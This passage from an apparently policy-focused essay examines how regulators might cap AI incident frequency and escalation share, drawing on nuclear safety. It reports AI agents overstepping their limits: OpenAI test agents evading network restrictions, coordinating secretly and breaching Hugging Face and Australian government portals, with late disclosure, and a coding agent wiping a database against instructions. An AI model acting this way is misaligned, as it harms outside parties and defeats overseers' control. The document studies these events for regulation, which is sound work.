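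These scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and scoring them took subjective judgement. The criteria come from an earlier framework by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote the assessment, so a low score partly reflects distance from SaferAI's ideal. The assessment predates Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. But the newer wording quoted above contains no numerical tolerance, so the finding about risk tolerance is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

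### Marginal and residual risk

Anyone setting a numerical limit also has to specify whether it applies to residual or marginal risk. Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer has applied its safeguards. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. If criminals use a model in ten attacks a year and would have carried out eight of them anyway with other tools, the residual figure is ten and the marginal figure is two.

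For a model that escapes from its developer, total and marginal risk are nearly the same, because the escape could not have happened without the model. For misuse they can differ greatly. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A developer can't reasonably be held responsible for all of that damage, so a limit on cyber misuse has to be at least partly marginal.

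The size of a marginal limit may depend on a poorly known baseline. Americans reported $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound. A rule that let a model add 1 percent to existing harm would allow $166 million in added losses a year based on the FBI's figure, or $5 billion based on the global estimate of about $500 billion.

Companies also choose different baselines. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's middle tier compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares cyber harm with a world without generative AI. These baselines stay fixed as the technology improves, but a baseline of what competitors have already released would change. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk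 system without comparable safeguards.

This makes some sense, because holding back a model achieves little if people can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. For example, if each model may add 0.00001 catastrophes a year to the risk from the one before, and companies take turns releasing models that add that much, the tenth model would pass even though it added 0.0001 compared with the start, ten times the allowance. Against a fixed baseline, the second model would fail.

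Paired limits have a further problem with marginal risk, which is that the increases in the two factors do not simply multiply. If the baseline has f incidents a year with an escalation share of s, and a model adds Δf to the first and Δs to the second, then:

added catastrophes a year = (f + Δf)(s + Δs) − fs = sΔf + fΔs + ΔfΔs

If there are 100 incidents a year and a share of 0.001 become catastrophic, there are 0.1 catastrophes a year on average. If a model then adds 10 incidents a year and raises the share by 0.001, there are 110 incidents with a share of 0.002, or 0.22 catastrophes a year, an increase of 0.12. Multiplying the two increases gives only 0.01, because it leaves out the added danger from the existing 100 incidents, which is most of the extra risk. A regulator who capped the increases at 10 and 0.001 and expected at most 0.01 extra catastrophes a year would underestimate the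 possible increase by a factor of twelve.

Capping the total frequency of incidents and the total share that become catastrophic avoids this mistake, but for misuse it would hold one developer responsible for what everyone else does. Capping only the increase that the developer causes is fairer to the developer, provided the regulator also estimates the baseline and uses the whole formula to calculate the added risk.

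### Proposals that come close

Koessler and colleagues would use risk estimates to help decide where to place capability thresholds. A regulator who adopted their limits on likelihood and severity could set a separate maximum likelihood for each level of severity. One limit for any harmful incident and another for a catastrophe would give two frequencies, much like the American figures for core damage and large early release. Like those figures, they would not cap the share of incidents that escalate.

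The earlier framework by Campos and colleagues also sets thresholds in pairs. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability. A key control indicator is a measurable stand-in for how well a safeguard works, such as the fraction of dangerous requests it blocks. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. A company that cannot meet that second threshold should pause development or deployment until it can.

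This would let a regulator set separate standards for prevention and mitigation, by requiring one control indicator for blocking attacks and another for detecting those that get through. But the controls apply only after a capability reaches its trigger, whereas paired limits would always apply. Campos and colleagues also want risk modelling to show that each pair of thresholds keeps residual risk below a tolerance for the harm itself. The scheme could therefore have many separate indicators and still let the developer choose the balance between how often incidents begin and what share of them escalate.

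*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, borrows from nuclear regulation. Government agencies would assign AI models to hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and require stronger safeguards at each higher level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would check the safeguards from inside the companies. Developers would no longer set the thresholds, but a hazard level describes how dangerous a model is and does not limit how often its safeguards may fail.

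OpenAI's leaders have since suggested limiting capability itself. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared standards for how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, and they would adjust the limits as safety techniques improve. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before a model passed a limit. The main measure would be perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It is also a poor measure of potential harm, because two models with the same perplexity could have very different safeguards.

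Anterola and colleagues come closest to separating the two factors. For each route by which someone might misuse a model, they calculate:

expected harm a year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The calculation subtracts the harm expected without AI, adds up the results for all the routes, and then adjusts for how people get access to the model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, restricted access counts as less than 1, and a model that anyone can download and modify may count as more than 1.

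Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year, a tenth of them succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to a fifth, there are 300 successes and the expected harm rises to $300 million. The extra attempts alone would have added $50 million, and the higher success rate alone $100 million. The remaining $50 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate.

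A regulator could use this formula to limit the number of attempts, the success rate or the average harm separately. If an incident means a successful attack, N × P is the incident frequency. But h is an average, so it doesn't give the escalation share. A thousand successful attacks that cost $2 million each have the same average harm as one attack that costs $2 billion and 999 that cost nothing. Under the billion-dollar definition in the state laws, only the second set contains a catastrophe. To find the escalation share, a regulator would have to split h into the probability of a catastrophe and the average harm with and without one. In their main calculations, Anterola and colleagues hold h fixed, so AI can make attacks more common and more successful but no more destructive.

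Anterola and colleagues also acknowledge how little data they have. Their cyber inputs are illustrative, and much of their evidence about capability comes from tests on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical threshold. For automated AI research, they look for a model that breaks the existing trend in AI progress instead of estimating harm. They intend the calculation to inform thresholds and audits rather than to decide whether a company may release a model.

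None of these proposals limits both the frequency of incidents and the share that escalate. Anterola and colleagues' breakdown of P already contains the arithmetic for such a pair of limits. An attack has to get through several phases, and P is the product of the probabilities of passing each one, given that the attacker has passed those before it. A phase may have alternative routes. If phishing gets an attacker into a network with probability 0.3, a software flaw does so with probability 0.2, and the two are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.44. Eliminating phishing would still leave a 0.2 chance of entry.

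Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year. Of these, 50 percent get into a network, 40 percent of those take control of important systems, and 10 percent of those cause a catastrophe. That makes two catastrophes a year. If an incident begins when an attacker takes control, there are 20 incidents a year and the escalation share is 0.1. If it begins when an attacker gets in, there are 50 incidents and the share is 0.04. A developer facing limits of 30 incidents a year and a share of 0.05 would exceed the share limit under the first definition and the incident limit under the second, even though the attacks and safeguards are the same.

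## Deciding when an AI incident has begun and when it is a catastrophe

A regulator who limits incidents and their escalation separately has to define when an incident begins and when it becomes a catastrophe. Reactor regulators chose core damage as the beginning, which works well. No single event works as well in every AI domain, but unauthorised access to someone else's computer system comes fairly close for cyberattacks and for misbehaviour by agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own).

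### Why core damage works

Core damage is physical and observable, and it is common to most accident sequences, whether they start with a broken pipe, a power failure or a mistake in the control room. It also comes before public harm, while the containment can still hold.

Other nuclear terms would have worked much worse. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that "loss of control" in nuclear documents can mean either a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or a missing radioactive source. A limit on how often control is lost would count both events equally.

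For the arithmetic, it matters most that nearly all accident sequences pass through the chosen event. Multiplying incident frequency by the escalation share gives only the catastrophes that do. In full:

catastrophe frequency = incident frequency × escalation share + frequency of catastrophes that bypass the event

The last term is usually small for today's reactors, but it could be large for AI. If a company gives an AI system full permission to run a power grid and the system runs it badly, the blackouts could kill people even though nobody broke in and the system stayed within its authorised scope.

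Existing definitions of an AI incident often start from harm instead. *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's AI website, explains that some cover potential harm, some actual harm and some both. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts events in which AI systems cause or nearly cause harm. If an incident begins only when harm occurs, a regulator can't learn anything from it about mitigation that happens before the public gets hurt. Including near-harm moves the starting point earlier, but then somebody has to decide how close to harm an event must come. Core damage avoids both problems because it describes the state of the plant.

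### Three AI candidates

For cyberattacks, an incident could begin when an attacker using AI gains access to a system without permission. Gaining access is a definite change, even without physical damage, because the attacker can now read files or run commands. Theft, spying and sabotage usually require access, though flooding a website with traffic does not. Access also normally comes before the serious harm.

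Access is weakest on observability because intruders try to hide, and a victim who finds one may never learn that the intruder used an AI model. The developer may see how the model was used in the attack but not the damage. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a Chinese-linked group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic could see enough to detect and disrupt the campaign.

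For weapons, an incident could begin when a model has given someone a substantial and usable part of what they need. Every catastrophe that depends on such help must include this event, which comes well before any public harm. But the event is only a piece of text, which the developer can find in its logs unless the user runs a downloaded model on a private computer. An expert then has to judge whether the text gave real help or repeated a textbook.

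A bigger problem with this candidate is that the developer can do little after completed assistance except ban the account and call the police. The rest of the mitigation is up to other people, whereas a reactor's owner still has a containment after core damage. The escalation share would therefore mostly measure how hard the weapon is to make and how good the police are. This makes completed assistance a sensible trigger for an alarm, but a poor basis for a share that the developer has to keep under a limit.

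For agents, an incident could begin when one acts outside its authorised scope, which can be observed only if somebody has written that scope down. Most routes to a loss of control would include this event, but so would many trivial errors. Stix and colleagues describe how OpenAI's Operator agent bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option, and how a coding agent wiped a company's live database after being told not to change anything. A Senate bill on AI risk, introduced in 2025, defines loss of control to include any harmful unpredictability and any operation "beyond the scope intended", so it would arguably cover both cases.

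An incident could instead be counted as beginning much later, at loss of control itself. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines this as a hypothetical state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. Starting there would leave very little mitigation to measure.

A better event lies between these two. An incident could begin when an agent accesses or changes an outside party's system without that party's permission. The event for cyberattacks is nearly the same, so one definition could cover both. It would exclude the wiped database, because the user had given the agent access. It would also exclude an agent that sabotages its own developer's safeguards. This omission is more serious, and a regulator would probably want to add that case explicitly.

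### Moving the starting point

Suppose a developer's agents cause one catastrophe per century on average, and that every catastrophe passes through all the stages in this invented example.

| An incident begins when | Incidents a year | Escalation share | Catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent does anything outside its instructions | 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| An agent gets into an outsider's system | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
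| The developer fails to stop an intruding agent within a day | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Somebody dies | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

If the limits are 10 incidents a year and a catastrophic share of 0.1, the developer passes only if an incident is counted from the point when it has failed to stop an agent within a day. Counting from any earlier point gives too many incidents, and counting only from a death makes the catastrophic share too high. A regulator therefore cannot set the two limits before defining when an incident begins.

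Defining incidents as starting early also means counting some prevention as mitigation, as with OpenAI's sandbox. If every out-of-scope action is an incident, then a permission check that blocks such an action within a fraction of a second lowers the share of incidents that become catastrophic.

### Where catastrophe starts

The other end of the escalation share needs a severity scale. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection, on 13 categories of harm, with five levels in each from Negligible to Catastrophic. MIT FutureTech, a research group, published numbers for a closely related scale when it asked experts how much harm 24 AI risks might cause between 2025 and 2030. Three of its ten categories look like this:

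| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Over 1 million people |
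| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance or global loss of privacy |

A loss of $50 billion has no level on this scale, because Level 4 stops at $10 billion and Level 5 starts at $100 billion. The word "catastrophic" also means something very different here than in the American state laws. An accident that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe in California and New York but only reach Level 3. A regulator who reserved the word for Level 5 would set the death threshold about 20,000 times higher than those laws do.

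The same level can also mean very different amounts of harm in different categories. In 2022, the Australian phone company Optus lost the data of 9.5 million customers in an ordinary hack (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). That would be Level 4 for privacy, the same level as several hundred thousand deaths. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, explains that the tracker's levels are not meant to be equivalent across categories. But MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level reached in any category, which makes sense only if the levels are roughly equivalent. A regulator who used that rule and set the threshold for catastrophe at Level 4 would count the Optus breach as a catastrophe if an AI agent had carried it out. It would be safer to name the categories that count and set a separate threshold for each.

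A language model rates the incidents in the tracker. Mylius's early spot checks suggested that its ratings might differ from a human's by one or two levels for about a fifth of incidents. MIT now reports that the tool agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. This is good enough for broad patterns but less reassuring for counting very rare events. If 1 incident in 1,000 is a real catastrophe and the tool wrongly rates one more as catastrophic, the measured escalation share doubles.

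An older scale on the AI Incident Database would inflate the catastrophic share even more, because its "Severe" level covers cases in which a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed". Near misses are worth recording, but they should not be counted as catastrophes.

Deaths and dollars also don't measure whether anyone can stop the harm, so Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research placed loss-of-control scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to interrupt the damage already under way. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for their cost to be estimated.

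They then named three degrees of loss of control. Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The line between Deviation and Bounded is $1.4 billion of harm. That figure is a 2011 American threshold for a cyberattack of national importance, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the scenarios were Bounded, four were Strict and none were Deviation.

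Both axes run from 0 to 100, using the same formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

A $1.4 billion event scores 62 and a $550 trillion event scores 100, though the second costs about 400,000 times as much. Stix and colleagues had no separate data for persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both axes. This is a weakness because every scenario falls on the diagonal and the graph shows only one measurement.

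Persistence is still a useful concept because it doesn't always match the amount of harm. An agent that copied itself onto thousands of computers and then did nothing would be very persistent but barely harmful. A faulty agent could also do serious harm without persisting, for example by blacking out a region for an hour. A regulator would want to know about the copying agent before it did any damage, but it would not show up in a cost estimate.

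### Testing criteria on real cases

Gomez and colleagues tested whether rules for spotting serious AI incidents work in practice. They wrote eight criteria and applied them to ten incidents, assessing existing laws as they stood in April 2026. They use "escalate" to mean calling for international coordination, regardless of whether the incident became a catastrophe.

An assessor applies the criteria in order, first checking whether AI was a cause and whether the case is in scope, since existing laws may exclude military uses. A case then escalates immediately, without proof of harm, if it involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of developer control. For all other cases, the assessor groups related incidents, rates the harm on five levels, and considers whether the harm crosses borders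 or is irreversible and whether the incident was a near miss.

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Spying with Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian-funded influence campaigns; disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
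| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear AI role, such as the spying campaign. They also identified the Moltbook case as a near miss. Security researchers got into Moltbook's database in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens, but little harm followed.

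The deepfake and psychological harm cases are more awkward. Gomez and colleagues report that both passed the severity test, which requires Level 4, once they grouped the individual events, but that neither reached Level 4 in any single category when they applied the scale's numbers. Both scored Level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way of adding categories together. So the decision to escalate these two cases seems to have come from the assessors' judgement rather than the written rule, though it may well have been right.

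Help with a weapon such as ricin is one of the automatic triggers, but the ricin case was excluded because the accused already knew some toxicology and investigators had not confirmed that he used AI. An incident count that requires proof of AI's involvement will probably understate the number of weapons incidents.

Gomez and colleagues found worse problems in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, which mostly require developers to report an incident only after it has caused harm. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. This is like recording damage to a nuclear reactor's core only when someone outside the plant gets hurt. Of the reporting triggers in the two laws, only SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls clearly applies without confirmed harm.

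Better wording alone would not fix this, because different parties hold different parts of the information. A developer may see its model help with a weapon but never learn what the user did next, while a hospital may see the victims but not the conversation. Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that some influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, so intelligence agencies and journalists had to find them. Definitions are also least detailed for manipulation, psychological harm and loss of control.

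Triggers can be measurable. European rules for financial firms use thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or losses above €100,000, and require firms to group incidents with the same root cause. But ten cases are a small test, and other assessors might have sorted some of them differently.

### Two breaches by OpenAI agents

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a good test case for these definitions. In *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*, Avcioglu (2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI security test ran code on 41 of the company's production machines, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. It reported no effect on its own customers' data.

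This incident began on 11 July if the starting point is access to an outsider's system, but in May if it is the first time agents got past their developer's restrictions. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that OpenAI's agents were already communicating without permission and reaching the internet in May. Under either definition, it was an incident and far from a catastrophe. It fits Stix and colleagues' Deviation category, since nothing disclosed suggests losses close to $1.4 billion. Under Gomez and colleagues' criteria, it might still go straight to international escalation as a loss of developer control.

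Counting the incidents is harder. According to Shivam, about 1,200 agents from separate test runs exchanged messages, and about 700 of them took part in the activity against Hugging Face. A regulator could record one incident, 41 or 700. One is the most reasonable count because the agents were not acting independently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack they coordinated over several days through a shared message board. Recording 700 incidents would make the escalation share look tiny because so many agents joined in.

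The other breach happened in Australia on 19 June, local time. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the safeguards of the public models, was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent retrieved non-public data, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

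This was also an incident by the access definition, and probably Negligible on the privacy scale. It does badly on observability, whereas core damage is a useful concept largely because regulators hear about it quickly. OpenAI recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of old agent runs, and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that an OpenAI executive later agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email.

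People found more incidents as they looked further. In September, Marles described agents' visits to three other Australian sites as "entirely normal". According to the later account, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare. By the time of the inquiry, OpenAI had confirmed that agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government sites. It had also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with misaligned agents.

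Whether a regulator counts incidents by victim or by cause can change the frequency of catastrophes, unlike moving the point at which an incident begins. Suppose one fault in OpenAI's agents leads to 100 breaches in a year, each costing $20 million, and the threshold for a catastrophe is $1 billion. If the regulator counts by victim, there are 100 incidents, no catastrophes and an escalation share of zero. If it counts by cause, there is one incident with $2 billion of damage, which is a catastrophe, and the escalation share is 1.

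The regulator has to use the same unit for incidents and for catastrophes, whichever unit it picks. A workable rule might merge breaches when the agents coordinated or when one breach led to another, and otherwise count each victim as a separate incident. The Hugging Face breach would then be one incident and the Medicare portal breach another. The regulator would still need a separate tally of the damage from shared faults, or it would miss the $2 billion.

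The access definition misses some warnings. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past its network restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. The agent had plainly left its authorised scope, but it apparently used the chatbot much as anyone else might, so the episode would not count.

### Harms with no starting event

Some harms have no clear starting point. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for continuous, low-level harms across a large population. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, though the estimate does not establish that ChatGPT caused them. This condition has no start date, and if each conversation counted as an incident, these incidents would far outnumber every other kind. The MIT tracker rates individual incidents, so it also misses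 harms that build up this way.

Paired limits do not fit such cases because the escalation share has no sensible denominator. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of the harm, much as banks watch fraud losses. If 7 users in 10,000 show the risk factors in a normal week, a regulator might set the tolerance at 9 in 10,000. With 700 million weekly users, reaching that tolerance would mean 140,000 more people at risk than in a normal week.

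This proposal is sensible, but it treats the present level as normal, which is uncomfortable. If the first 490,000 cases are already intolerable, an alarm for increases will not detect that. A regulator would also need a ceiling on the level, and it would need companies to measure the same thing, which they do not do yet. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness, while Anthropic has looked for conversations that might leave users less able to act for themselves.

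Loss of control may be one of these slow harms. Stix and colleagues warn that people may struggle to identify when they lost control, especially in advance. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, so they propose warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across several deployments, and Level 5 means that corrective measures no longer work. The levels describe the state of the whole field, so nobody can use them to count incidents. But a regulator could use them to recognize when the count is no longer the right thing to watch, for example if agents caused few breaches but their developers were finding them steadily harder to correct.

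## Measuring how often AI incidents begin

Once a regulator has defined what counts as an incident, somebody has to notice each one, report it, merge duplicate reports and label it correctly. To compare one year or developer with another, the regulator also has to divide the count by how much people used the AI. Public counts are not yet good enough to enforce a limit on incident frequency, but developers' own logs might be if outsiders could check them.

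### From an event to a count

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between an event and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's scope. The losses multiply, so if each filter let through 80 percent of the cases that reached it, the database would contain about 26 percent of all cases.

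Sudden, dramatic harm to vocal English speakers is likely to pass the filters, but a quiet intrusion into a server may fail at the first one. The Medicare portal breach nearly failed there, since OpenAI recorded it almost two months late.

A prominent incident can produce dozens of news stories, so counting incidents requires working out which reports describe the same event. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) started with about 683 million records, mostly news articles, and used keywords and a language model to find 264,776 reports of specific AI incidents. Software then grouped these reports into 54,386 incidents. A report could join a group only if the software matched it to every report already there. In an early trial, a report needed to match only one member of a group, and more than 260,000 reports merged into a single "incident".

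The strict rule, by contrast, overcounts incidents. On a test set of 351 real incidents, it produced 476 groups, 36 percent too many, presumably because it split some incidents into several groups. At that rate, a developer with 8 real incidents would appear to have 11 and would exceed a limit of 10.

Labelling was even less accurate. On test cases, the model that labelled the whole dataset chose the correct risk level out of four only 54 percent of the time. Labels this unreliable could not show whether a developer had exceeded a limit on one kind of incident.

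RiskNet also shows how unevenly the news covers AI incidents. About 30 percent of incidents had a single report, and together they accounted for 6 percent of all reports, while the most heavily covered incident had 151. Zhang and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent of 2.53 to the most heavily covered incidents. On the usual reading of that exponent, incidents with at least 100 reports are about a third as common as those with at least 50.

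This exponent describes news coverage, so using it to predict how harmful incidents are would be a mistake. A chatbot's embarrassing answer may get a hundred stories, while a serious breach that the victim keeps secret may get none.

### News databases, mandatory reports and developers' logs

Databases built from news reports are the easiest source to get, but their counts partly reflect what journalists find interesting. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 incidents from two public databases. They warn that such databases may over-report sensational cases such as deepfake impersonations. The databases may also under-report problems that companies find during development and testing, and AI use that employees or students hide.

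Large, well-known companies also get more coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links more of them to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet. That could be because OpenAI is less careful than other companies, or because it has more users or gets more press coverage.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, cannot show how often agents fail because it does not count how often people ran them without trouble. One research site supplies its largest block of records, and companies that disclose more failures become more visible. A malware campaign gets one record however many victims it has. None of the registry's 487 records establishes which tools the agent could use.

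Mandatory reports should be more complete because they don't depend on press interest. But by November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Because the deadline depends on discovery, developers won't report incidents they don't detect.

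California may soon collect more reports of AI incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September the governor asked for ways to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to what developers must report. The recommendations he released on 18 November would expand incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

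Counting incidents that did no harm could provide much more data. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm.

The public will see less than the state does. California is due to start publishing yearly reports in 2027, but the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) notes that they will combine the incidents and remove names. An outsider could follow the total but couldn't tell whether a particular developer was over its limit.

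Developers' logs are potentially the best source. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says that public databases contain high-level information, while developers can collect comprehensive data about their own systems that outsiders cannot analyse. Logs can also include failures that a safeguard caught before the AI acted. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting such records from the organisations that use AI, since public databases can't supply them. Logs can also show how many tasks the AI performed, so a regulator could get both the number of incidents and the amount of use from the same source.

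Apart from the risk of deliberate under-reporting, the main weakness of incident logs is that better monitoring makes a developer look worse. Suppose a developer has 100 real incidents one year and detects 30 percent of them. The next year it has only 80 but detects 60 percent. Its logged incidents rise from 30 to 48, even though it has become safer. A regulator could correct for this by staging harmless intrusions and measuring how many the developer notices. If the developer notices 60 percent of them, the regulator could estimate from the 48 logged incidents that the true total was about 80.

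### Testing news counts against official crash reports

For self-driving cars, researchers can compare news reports with a mandatory record. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and to report the cars' annual mileage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this record with the AI Incident Database. In October 2025 the database had 1,200 incidents of all kinds, a small fraction of RiskNet's total. Of these, 75 were incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025.

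The two sources barely agreed. From January 2019, the news database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Reporting delays averaged 170 days, so Abraham and colleagues also tried shifting one series by up to six months. The best correlation they found was 0.199, which was not statistically significant. (The paper says the two series overlap for 85 months, but the dates it gives span only 74, so the exact coefficients deserve some caution.)

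They then borrowed an idea from public health, where agencies with poor data on an epidemic classify its phase instead of estimating the exact number of cases. Their six phases for AI incidents run from "no evidenced occurrence" to "rare and mitigated". The phase for a given month was the same in the news data and the state data 15.3 percent of the time, compared with the 9.7 percent expected by chance.

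Risk scores based on news data sometimes moved in the opposite direction from recorded collisions. After the self-driving company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, the average risk score rose, while Cruise's collisions in the state record fell almost to zero. A regulator relying on news would have thought a successful intervention had made things worse.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should interpret the counts using what they know about the industry. They read the reports and picked out Waymo's first incident in California and Cruise's arrival and exit as the main changes in risk. This approach is sensible, but they made these judgements themselves with hindsight, so the result doesn't show that an independent panel would reach the same answer. Expert judgement of this kind could also help a regulator decide where to investigate but be too imprecise for enforcing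 a numerical limit.

The study also rated the severity of its 75 incidents by their impact on national security. It rated 96 percent as negligible or minor and only three as "substantial". Those three included allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driving software, but neither of two well-known fatal crashes, involving Tesla in 2016 and Uber in 2018. A regulator therefore can't use the 96 percent figure to estimate what share of incidents did little physical harm.

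### Incidents per task and incidents per year

An incident count means little without exposure, the amount of use during which incidents could have happened. Abraham and colleagues had mileage figures for December 2020 to November 2024, when the database recorded 39 incidents over 23.4 million autonomous miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly rate seemed to fall, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). All the miles were driven in California, but some of the incidents happened elsewhere, so the two figures don't quite match.

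Most AI systems have no measure of use equivalent to miles driven. For deepfakes, the study had to estimate exposure from the number of people who had bookmarked eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Bookmarks reflect interest in the tools but are a poor measure of how many deepfakes people made.

With AI agents, the obvious unit is the task, but the choice of unit can change the result a great deal. Here is an invented developer whose agents become more popular and take on longer work:

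| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 60 million |
| Average length of a task | 6 minutes | 1 hour |
| Incidents | 20 | 60 |
| Incidents per million tasks | 2 | 1 |
| Incidents per million hours | 20 | 1 |

Incidents per task halve and incidents per hour fall by 95 percent, but the total number of incidents triples. If 1 in 1,000 incidents becomes a catastrophe in both years, the expected number of catastrophes rises from 0.02 to 0.06 a year.

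A limit meant to keep catastrophes rare should use the yearly count of incidents, because the public bears the total risk. A limit on the rate per task alone would let that risk keep growing as use increased. The rate per task is still worth measuring because it can show whether a developer's safeguards are improving, and it allows a fairer comparison between large and small developers.

### Are incidents per use falling?

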